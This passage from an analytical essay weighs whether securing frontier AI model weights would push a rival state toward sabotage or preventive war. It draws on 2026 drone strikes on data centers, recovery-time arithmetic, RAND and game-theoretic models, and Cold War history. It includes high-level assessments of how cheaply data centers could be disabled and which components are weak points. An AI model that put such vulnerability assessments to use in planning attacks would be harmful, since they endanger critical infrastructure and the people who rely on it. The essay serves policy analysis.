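| Outside power and water supplies | None | Medium, since other users may suffer too |
| Drones and missiles | None | High |

Supply chains give China an unusual opportunity for sabotage. Harris and Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI advises the US government, found that American data centers depend on Chinese manufacturers for transformers and other essential parts, some with waiting lists of several years. China could delay shipments and blame high demand. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, also identifies this dependence as a chokepoint and a lasting opening for attack. Harris and Harris doubt that inspecting deliveries would be enough against a state that controls so much of the supply chain, and they expect switching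 suppliers to take years.

A rival that had lost its access to a developer's networks could therefore target suppliers or the electricity grid before it considered missiles. However, interfering with suppliers is slow. A state has to tamper with parts long before they reach the site, and withholding parts delays future data centers without stopping work at existing ones. In a sudden crisis, a government that had made no such preparations might decide that only cutting the power or attacking openly would work quickly enough. Securing the networks could then push it toward more visible force.

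Physical attacks may be cheap. In November 2024 Harris and Harris toured an American data center with former special forces soldiers and intelligence professionals. They concluded that an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion site for more than six months. One of the former soldiers estimated the cost, and the site's head of security estimated the repair time: "A year? Six months at least." According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the brothers also learned of an attempted attack on one component of an American AI data center that would have closed the site for months if it had succeeded.

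These are expert opinions about one unnamed site and a secondhand account of another, and the brothers removed the details that would let readers check them. They also found that simple, inexpensive additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack. Since no defense is perfect, they want security good enough to reveal who was responsible for an attack, so that the United States can credibly threaten to retaliate. In recommending this, they acknowledge that a small physical attack might be deniable, which would make it more tempting than a missile strike.

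Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) names cooling systems, transformers and generators as components whose loss can shut down a large group of chips. Companies can reinforce buildings, put them underground, jam drones or install air defenses, but Brookings warns that these measures are expensive and may still fail against repeated swarms of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. The risk is greatest for American data centers in unstable regions such as the Persian Gulf, where a rival could hit American computing power without attacking the United States itself.

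### Attacks on data centers in 2026

On March 1, 2026, during the American military operation against Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Two of Amazon's three zones in the Emirates went offline, and water from the fire suppression systems added to the damage. Drones hit the Bahrain site again weeks later, and Tom's Hardware dates the last reported strike to early April.

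Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that customers can carry on if one zone fails. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this arrangement failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September Amazon announced it could not recover data held only in one of the Emirates zones, and that its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. The attacks put the buildings out of use for more than six months but interrupted most customers' work for much less time.

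Ukraine carried out a larger campaign in October, after Russian strikes on its own data centers. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, between October 8 and 11. Yandex had practiced for the loss of one data center but not three. The drones then struck sites belonging to Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and sites serving the social network VKontakte. The strikes disrupted banking, ride-hailing and AI chatbots.

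Four specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. They thought soot drawn in by the cooling fans could have ruined the electronics of its three supercomputers, and that scarce Nvidia chips might take years to replace. But on October 26 Yandex announced that all three machines were undamaged and that it was installing them at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Yandex has an interest in playing down its losses. If its account is accurate, AI training will be interrupted until the move is complete.

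Ordinary services also recovered faster than the first forecasts suggested. Yandex had restored every service's key functions by October 29, three weeks after the first strike, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). But it never recovered 2.84% of its cloud customers' data, which had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Industry sources in Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026) said replacing the destroyed equipment could take up to six months.

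Heavier weapons do damage that is harder to repair. On October 19 a Russian ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment at a data center of the Ukrainian company Datagroup, which said it could not restore the site, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

All these attacks happened in wars already under way, and none is publicly known to have interrupted the training of a frontier model. They are good evidence that data centers are easy to damage, but weak evidence that a state would start a conflict to damage one. The targets were also small by frontier standards. Yandex's Kaluga site, the largest data center in Russia, has a capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Frontier AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts, according to Help Net Security's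 *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

### How quickly a developer could recover

The delay to a single training run is roughly

work lost since the last sound copy + time to find the fault + time to replace equipment

If a company saves a checkpoint (a copy of the unfinished model) every day and keeps it elsewhere, it loses at most a day's training in an open strike, plus the time it needs to find other chips. Covert tampering can cause a longer delay. If engineers notice it after 21 days and need another 10 to trace it, the company loses 31 days, even though all its equipment still works. Checkpoints are less useful if the intruder has altered them too.

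Spare capacity shortens the delay from a strike. A developer that loses a fraction f of its chips for R months loses about f × R months of work. Losing a quarter of its chips for six months would set it back about 1.5 months, and losing half for a year would set it back about six months. The developer could reduce the delay to its research by moving chips over from serving customers. If it used 40% of its chips for research and 60% for customers, then lost a quarter of the total, it could keep research at full speed by cutting customers' share to 35% of the original total.

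That would cost the company a lot of revenue, and chips at different sites aren't fully interchangeable, because the largest training runs need thousands of chips with fast connections between them. Yandex could move its supercomputers to separate locations because each works independently, but a single giant cluster would be harder to replace.

A developer can also spread one training run over several places, as Google did with Gemini Ultra. This protects the run only if it can continue after losing a site. If each of four sites has a 10% chance of going down, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%, so a run that needs all four is more fragile than one at a single site. A run that can continue on any three is much safer. Extra sites also mean more staff to vet and more connections to guard.

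AI can help with defense because the leading developers have the strongest models first and can use them to look for flaws in their own software and unusual activity on their networks. If open models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity, as Barry found, developers have that long to fix the flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them too. But attackers can buy access to strong commercial models much sooner, as the three people who broke into OpenAI in September did. AI also does little to help a site that is waiting for a new electrical transformer.

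### How much delay sabotage could buy in 2026

No public record shows how long a state could delay a frontier project. Barnett and Scher list the effectiveness of different kinds of sabotage among the questions that still need research. The estimates below are rough judgments based on the historical cases, the 2026 attacks and the recovery times above.

| Campaign | Delay to each developer attacked | Delay to the American frontier |
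|---|---|---|
| One covert operation against one developer | Days to two months | Little or none |
| Repeated covert operations against all the leading developers | One to four months | One to three months |
| A strike that disables one large site | One to three months | Up to a month |
| Strikes on many sites and their power supplies | Six months to several years | Six months to several years |

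The delay to the American frontier is shorter in the middle rows because some developers would escape serious damage and keep working. A worm that spread through shared suppliers could do more harm than the table shows, and a developer with its research concentrated at one site could lose more than three months from a single strike.

On these estimates, covert sabotage would delay American AI development by less than the six months that Delaney uses as a threshold. In the first example of the attack formula, sabotage had a 0.5 chance of success. If success means a six-month delay, even 0.2 is probably too high. At 0.2, the expected loss averted after hardening is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 12.6, well below the cost of 25, so a rival that could no longer steal the model would still wait.

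A shorter delay could be worth the risk to a rival if automated research had already made each month of lead more valuable. Checkpoints would also be less useful, because a company running thousands of automated researchers loses their work for every day its chips are offline. Protection against insiders and network intrusion would then matter more to the leader, but a rival that wanted a long delay would have to rely mainly on striking many sites in a nuclear-armed country.

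## Whether a nuclear-armed rival would strike first

No nuclear power has ever launched a preventive attack on another's territory. Researchers who ask whether AI could change this disagree mainly about how much leaders would expect AI to shift the balance of power.

### What raises and lowers the pressure

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash consider what would follow politically if rapid progress toward AGI continued, without addressing whether AGI is near. After examining three scenarios, they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions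 but compares the likelihood of preventive attacks in general, which would include strikes that never grew into wars.

The later version rests on four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

| Variable | What raises the pressure to attack | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | AGI quickly brings explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and the first state to have it keeps them | AGI spreads slowly through economies and armies, so a state that is behind has time to catch up |
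| Effectiveness of an attack | AGI depends on a few vulnerable sites | Data centers are dispersed, hardened and redundant |
| Cost of an attack | Leaders think they can avoid a general war | Leaders expect an attack to bring a general war |
| Expected conflict with the rival | Leaders think the rival will attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger | Leaders think they could live with a stronger rival |

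Three of these are in the attack formula, as the loss from falling behind (V), the chance that an attack succeeds (s) and the loss from attacking (K). The formula leaves out part of the last one. A government that expects war anyway has less to lose by starting it. In the earlier example with V at 100, a missile strike on a hardened project would avert a loss of 50.4 but bring a loss of 60, so the rival waits. Suppose its leaders also see a 25% chance of a later war in which they would lose a further 60, and believe that a successful strike now would prevent it. With a 0.8 chance of success, the strike averts another 0.25 × 60 × 0.8 = 12 in expected losses. The total averted loss is then 62.4, which is more than the 60 lost by attacking, so the rival attacks.

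Securing the weights makes a lead last longer if it keeps rivals from stealing them. Patell and Guest note that adversaries might see less reason for war if they expected an American advantage to be temporary. Protecting the buildings makes an attack less worthwhile. The RAND study recommends dispersed and hardened data centers for this reason, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave theirs exposed.

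The finding about monopolies is a problem for critics of hardening. A state that already had AGI would know that the technology worked and might have better weapons and defenses because of it, while a state that was falling behind would have to attack a stronger opponent over a technology that might fall short of expectations. If China stole the first American AGI, it would end an American monopoly, and the United States would be more likely than China to attack. Better security would remove this reason for war, although China might still end the monopoly with its own research.

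Everything in the RAND framework depends on what leaders believe, so Clark questions whether to help governments understand how powerful AI may become. People who work on AI policy normally want this, but leaders who were convinced of AI's potential power would be more likely to consider an attack. Clark thinks keeping them ignorant sounds crazy, but doesn't find the case for informing them conclusive.

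RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on past power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons, argues that uncertainty about what AGI will do could make the pressure to attack especially strong. But that uncertainty could also discourage leaders from taking a great risk to avoid a danger when they can't judge how large it is or when it will come.

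### Why leaders might hold back

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that either country would go to war over apparently harmless laboratory work. An attack might fail to eliminate the rival's program. Superintelligence is also still theoretical, and politicians with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. The same complacency that makes governments careless about losing control of AI could thus make them less likely to start a preventive war.

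This reassurance depends on politicians remaining skeptical. Rendall and colleagues allow an exception when a rival is on the verge of a decisive advantage. The Cuban missile crisis is a precedent, since the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war rather than let Soviet missiles stay in Cuba. They also note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Securing models against theft would weaken that reassurance.

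James Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues gives a reason why even a well-informed nuclear-armed rival might not strike first. Fearon thinks a state with enormous economic and conventional military advantages from AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. To disarm the rival, it would have to find and destroy almost every weapon at once, without ever having rehearsed the operation under real conditions. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead.

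If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons discourage a preventive attack in two ways. They make it very dangerous to strike the country that is ahead in AI, and they protect the country that is behind, so it has less to fear from waiting. Both effects hold only while leaders trust their weapons. If Chinese leaders came to believe that an American AI could soon find their submarines and mobile launchers, waiting would look much more dangerous, while an attack would be just as dangerous as before.

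Good evidence for that belief would be hard to get. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. His argument is persuasive for a calm government with time to check its sources, but less so for one in a crisis over Taiwan, which might attack because of a bad report if it feared that the other side was about to attack.

The same doubts weaken the usual case for racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe that Americans who want to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, a rival that sees itself losing has strong reasons to attack. If superintelligence would not be decisive, an attack is less likely, but the United States also has less reason to race.

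Delaney's figures imply a 42% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, but this includes covert sabotage and assumes that the United States is on course to develop superintelligence alone. Someone could accept that estimate and still think war unlikely, so it does not necessarily contradict the low probability in the RAND study. The remaining disagreement would be about whether sabotage alone could cause so long a delay, which evidence from past campaigns makes doubtful.

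### What the game models assume

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a game-theoretic model of the AI race in which the United States and China each choose once. Both economies would grow most if the countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage.

In an example with invented payoffs, two countries each get 3 if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each country therefore gains 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other does. But if each act of sabotage also added a 5% chance of a war that lowered the saboteur's payoff by 20, the expected loss of 1 would cancel that gain. So whether the two countries sabotage each other depends on how likely sabotage is to escalate.

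Root then adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of striking preemptively, and finds that each makes the competition less stable. The result for repeated play is discouraging, because repetition often helps rivals cooperate in games of this kind by letting them punish cheating in the next round. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of AI to others.

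In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also expect shared dangers to make cooperation more stable. In their basic model, two identical countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI, and the other still gets some benefit from it.

Suppose that developing AGI first is worth 10 to a country and coming second is worth 4. If only one country accelerates, its chance of being first rises from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 1.8. AGI built in haste also harms both countries by an amount D.

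- If the rival goes at the normal pace, accelerating adds an 80% chance of the harm. A country should hold back if 0.8D > 1.8, so if D is above 2.25.
- If the rival accelerates, there is already an 80% chance of the harm, and joining in adds only 20 points. A country should accelerate if 0.2D < 1.8, so if D is below 9.

Between 2.25 and 9, each country does best by matching the other's choice. Both could settle on caution, or both could get stuck racing, in which case neither would gain by slowing down alone.

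*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* comes to a bleaker conclusion because the race in Tan's model is already under way and coming second is worth almost nothing. "Preemption" there means deploying AGI before a rival does, not attacking it. Let V be the value of winning, S the value of coming second and p the chance of a catastrophe that costs both countries D. The advantage of winning is

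(V − pD) − (S − pD) = V − S

Countries may deploy AGI despite expecting a net loss, because the potential catastrophe would be equally bad for them if a rival deployed it first. Tan calls the range of conditions in which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. Sharing the winner's gains or making the winner liable for the damage could eliminate this region.

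| Model | What each country chooses | Can it attack the other? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root, simplest version | Whether to cooperate or sabotage | Yes, by sabotage | Both sabotage |
| Abraham and colleagues | Whether to develop AGI at a normal or faster pace | No | Both may race, but large shared risks make restraint more stable |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | When to deploy AGI | No | Both deploy too early, however large the shared risk |

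Two of the three models therefore concern haste and have little direct bearing on war. Tan's result is also consistent with a country taking the danger of nuclear retaliation into account. The catastrophe in that model drops out of the country's calculation because it is a threat whether or not the country acts, whereas retaliation would result from the country's own attack.

The models give some support to the claim that better security speeds up the race. A state that comes second does better if it can steal the winner's AGI. If theft raised the value of coming second from 4 to 7 in the example above, the value of accelerating alone would fall from 1.8 to 0.9. Theft would also, in effect, force the winner to share its gains. But these models treat AGI as a single prize, and a real thief may get an outdated model or lack the chips to use it.

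### How players behave in exercises

Exercises with human players allow for confusion and distrust, which the equations leave out. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. The game's developers say that a government that thinks it is falling behind sometimes uses military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and that this concern has grown over time.

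Players don't suffer the consequences of a nuclear war, and they may want to see something dramatic before the session ends. The game shows that people who are losing such a race can come to see force as an option, but it doesn't show how often a real government would use it.

### Strikes on nuclear programs

The closest historical cases are attacks on countries that were trying to build nuclear weapons. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran, so it could do little to retaliate. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that the raid led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons program, though by a slower technical route.

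In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria, which denied that the building was a reactor, not to retaliate. A state might hope to keep a single act of sabotage against an AI project quiet in the same way, but it could not hide the bombing of data centers across the United States.

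Iran was able to retaliate when Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025. Israel began a large air campaign on June 13, and nine days later American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, others at an American base in Qatar. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by up to two years. But international inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and in 2026 the United States attacked Iran again. During that conflict, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Even a successful strike may therefore have to be repeated, and the target can choose where to retaliate.

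None of these targets had nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States attacked partly to act before the other country could deter them. China and the United States have both had nuclear weapons for decades, so it is too late to attack either one before it can retaliate with them.

American leaders decided against attacking China's nuclear program even before China had a bomb. Between 1960 and 1964, US officials considered air strikes, commando raids from Taiwan and a joint operation with the Soviet Union. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether Khrushchev would help to stop China or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study then concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided to let China's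 first nuclear test happen rather than make an unprovoked attack. China exploded its first bomb a month later.

The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1969, after fighting broke out on its border with China, which by then had a small nuclear arsenal. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. Historians disagree about whether Moscow was serious or wanted to frighten Beijing into talks, which began in October. The Soviet Union did not attack, although China could have done it far less damage than the United States and China could do to each other today.

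These cases suggest that preventive attacks on nuclear powers are very unlikely, but the cases are few, and none involved a technology that leaders expected to make their own nuclear weapons ineffective. Nuclear weapons also don't deter every attack. Iranian missiles hit Israel, and Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers. However, both attackers were already being bombed, so they had much less to lose by attacking than China or the United States would.

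### Japan's attack in 1941

The oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is the leading example of a denial policy that ended in war. Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and within weeks the freeze became a complete oil embargo. Britain and the Dutch East Indies also cut off supplies. Japan had enough oil for perhaps two years, and less if it had to fight.

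Japan's navy was also weakening relative to the American navy. In late 1941, Japanese planners estimated that their fleet had roughly 70% of the American navy's strength, and they expected this to fall to about 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944 as the United States completed a huge shipbuilding program. Many of them doubted that Japan could win a long war, but they preferred a poor chance in 1941 to a worse one later, and hoped that early victories would persuade the Americans to negotiate. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor mainly to keep the American fleet from interfering while it seized the oil fields of Southeast Asia.

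Japan's case shows that a weaker state may knowingly attack a much stronger one if waiting looks worse. It also supports the idea that a state denied one way of getting something essential may use force to get it another way. But Japan expected to capture oil to replace what it had lost, whereas a Chinese strike on American data centers would not give China the models.

The embargo also deprived Japan of something more essential than stolen model weights are to China. Japan's economy and armed forces depended on oil, and its shrinking reserves gave its leaders a deadline. China can build competitive models without stealing American weights, and it has no dwindling stock of stolen models to create a similar deadline. Export controls on advanced chips are closer to the oil embargo, because China needs chips and has struggled to make enough of the best ones.

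The demands attached to an embargo matter too. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the United States wanted it to withdraw its troops before normal trade resumed. Japanese leaders saw this as giving up their empire. A company that secures its model weights demands nothing from Beijing, though the US government might make demands later if the US lead in AI became large enough.

Japan did not have to fear nuclear retaliation either, so its leaders could imagine losing badly and still having a country afterward. Its attack in 1941 is a reason to take seriously how desperate a declining state may become, but it is weak evidence about whether such a state would risk a nuclear exchange.

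### American plans for coming second

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS report on what the United States should do if China is about to win the race to AGI. It recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise on stopping China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, but he does not think China is single-mindedly pursuing it.

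Stokes's report considers how a "laggard state" might interfere with the leader. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports his view that the laggard could sabotage AGI systems by sending people in or by cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The laggard could also bomb data centers, but *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes his warning that this would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

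Stokes went further at an online event in early September, saying that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, according to 华侨网's Chinese-language account of the *South China Morning Post*'s report. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, called it extremely reckless to attack data centers because of what China might or might not do with them.

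Chinese commentators responded angrily. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and targets in the United States. He also called for a stronger nuclear arsenal and said his aim was to deter a war. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, told Kankan News that Americans were treating AGI like a nuclear weapon when it was closer to the internet, a foundation for other technologies. He took the proposal as a sign of American impatience.

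Neither side's comments are government policy, and some headlines presented a recommendation to hold rehearsals as a recommendation to bomb. The report is still useful evidence of how strategists think when they imagine their own country is behind. Stokes doubts that AGI would guarantee dominance but still wants the government to prepare for intervention, so a state may consider force well before it is certain of losing everything.

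Stokes would also have the United States consider intervening before it tried theft, the reverse of the order in the substitution argument. Perhaps he thinks theft is too unreliable to wait for. According to 华侨网, he admits that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organized to steal technology. A country with better spies, such as China, might be more willing to let its rival finish first and then steal the result.

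Hu's threats should discourage an American strike by making its likely consequences clearer. But public talk of American strikes could make China more likely to strike. If it convinced Chinese leaders that the United States would use force rather than accept second place, they would have more reason to think conflict was inevitable and to fear what the United States might do with a secure lead.

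## Atomic spies and the preventive war debate, 1945–1954

Soviet spies obtained the design of the atomic bomb before the United States had tested it, and the Soviet Union exploded a copy four years later. During those years and for some time afterward, some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union while it was still weak. This case can be used to argue that theft keeps the peace, because the spies shortened a monopoly that the United States might have exploited. It also offers an argument for securing AI models, because the country that debated an attack was the one whose secrets had been stolen.

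### What the spies passed to Moscow

The Manhattan Project, America's wartime atomic program, developed two kinds of bomb. The Hiroshima bomb was fairly simple but used a rare form of uranium that was very hard to separate. The other used plutonium, which reactors could produce, but its explosives had to squeeze the plutonium evenly from every side within microseconds. Scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, struggled with this problem for more than a year before testing a plutonium bomb in July 1945.

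Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He had also worked on gaseous diffusion, one of the methods for separating uranium. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for Congress by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, explains that his information on this method could spare the Soviets the expense of building plants that used worse ones. The Americans had built three uranium plants, each using a different process, before finding that gaseous diffusion was far better than the other two.

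Other spies also passed on information and materials. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, sketched the molds for the bomb's explosive charges, and the British physicist Allan Nunn May handed over samples of uranium. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, described the plutonium bomb, apparently before Fuchs did, according to Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*. Another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, was unknown to the public for decades until historians identified him, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

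The bomb the Soviet Union tested on August 29, 1949, closely copied the American plutonium design. Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, could not tell his scientists that much of his guidance came from espionage.

### How much time the theft saved

The first Soviet atomic test came 49 months after the first American one. Many Western officers and politicians had expected it to take much longer, according to The New York Review of Books.

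In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet program by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that four men together had sped it up by at least 18 months, though it accepted that the Soviets might have ended the American monopoly without their help. The committee included Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, among the four without proof that he had been a spy. Neither estimate drew on Soviet records or took account of Hall.

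Historians with access to Soviet sources have made similar estimates. David Holloway of Stanford University believes that stolen secrets saved the Soviets months or even years, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), he judged that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen secrets. A Soviet test in September 1951 supports this estimate, because the bomb was the Soviets' own design. It was lighter than their copy of the American bomb and about twice as powerful.

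Kurchatov told a party official that espionage had let his program bypass many laborious stages of research. But he also needed uranium, which the Soviet Union had very little of at first. He reportedly said that about 100 tons of uranium captured in Germany had saved a year. By some estimates, espionage saved only slightly more time than that. Britain's experience also suggests that building a bomb took more than knowledge. British scientists had helped to design the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, yet Britain took from January 1947 to October 1952 to build one, because it gave the project far fewer resources than Stalin gave his. A state with stolen model weights but few chips would face a similar difficulty.

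Stolen information about the hydrogen bomb was much less useful. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas that turned out to be wrong, and Soviet scientists worked on one of them without success until early 1954, as Holloway recounts in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in August 1953, was an original design. But intelligence from America had first prompted Soviet interest in such weapons, and each later sign of American progress made the Soviet effort more urgent. This is evidence against the idea that a rival feels less need to race when it can watch the leader.

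### Theodore Hall's reasons

Hall explained himself more than fifty years later in a written statement quoted by The Spokesman-Review. He said that in 1944 he had worried about an American atomic monopoly, especially if a depression followed the war. His wife recalled him saying that the United States "might become a very reactionary power after the war" and use a monopoly to dictate to the rest of the world. By the summer of 1944, with the German army retreating, he also suspected that the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*.

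Other spies may have had similar motives. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that some of them wanted to create a balance of terror quickly, so that the West would not launch a preventive war.

This is an early form of the argument that theft makes the world safer. Hall feared what the country with the monopoly would do, while critics of securing AI models worry mainly about its rival, but both arguments hold that theft keeps the peace by making the two sides more equal. Hall's fear had some basis, since some prominent Americans soon proposed using the monopoly to force the Soviet Union to give way. But he was explaining a decision that many people considered treason, long after the United States had lost its monopoly without using it that way.

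### The advocates of preventive war

The philosopher Bertrand Russell hoped to prevent a later nuclear war by bringing every country under an international authority while only one country had the bomb. Scholars still disagree about how far he was prepared to go. Perkins concludes in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war between 1945 and 1948. David Blitz replies in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell wanted to set conditions the Soviets could meet and threaten war if they refused, to avoid having to fight one. The difference matters less than it seems, because such a threat works only if the country making it is prepared to attack.

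John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory, was less ambiguous about preventive war. In 1950 he reportedly said that if others wanted to bomb the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

The idea also had supporters inside the military. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a board of officers and scientists that studied the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. The board warned that a surprise atomic attack could be devastating and that the only effective defense was to strike first. It therefore wanted the United States to change its definition of aggression. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed these passages before sending the report to President Truman and told him that such a change was a political decision.

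General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, went further in a report published in 1947. He argued that building a force intended to eventually destroy another country is an act of war, so destroying that force first is self-defense. By that definition, almost any preventive attack would be legitimate, since the attacker decides what the force is for. In 1950 he told an interviewer that, if ordered to, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". The Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post. That August, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews had said in a speech that the United States should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace".

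Truman was unpersuaded. He wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

The press took the proposal seriously. Time's *Background For War* (1950) concluded that a preventive war would be a terrible blunder, though it conceded that America's effective superiority in atomic weapons would never be greater. It estimated that the Soviets already had between 10 and 60 bombs hidden away, which an attack on their factories would not destroy, and it expected the Red Army to overrun Western Europe in the meantime. It probably overestimated the Soviet stockpile, which may still have held fewer than ten bombs.

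### Why the government said no

Truman's advisers gave their reasons in *NSC 68*, a secret strategy paper from April 1950. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Paul Nitze of the State Department led the team that wrote it, a few months after the Soviet test and the communist victory in China.

Nitze's team began with the best case for war. Its supporters said the Soviet Union was in effect already fighting and held back from open force only because it was not yet ready. Some added that democracies might not arm themselves properly unless they were at war. The team called this "a powerful argument in the light of history" but rejected it because an atomic attack probably would not make the Soviet government surrender. Soviet forces could still occupy most of Europe and Asia, and the countries the United States wanted to protect would suffer most in the long war that followed.

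They also thought that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive", and that it would be hard to build a decent international order afterward. They allowed an exception if a Soviet attack was already under way or about to begin, which would make an American strike preemptive. Otherwise, they recommended rapid rearmament. They expected the Soviets to have about 200 atomic bombs by 1954 and wanted the United States to be much stronger before then.

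They based their military judgment on earlier studies. In 1949 a committee under Air Force General Hubert Harmon had examined a plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities. According to Gentile, it concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might strengthen the population's will to fight.

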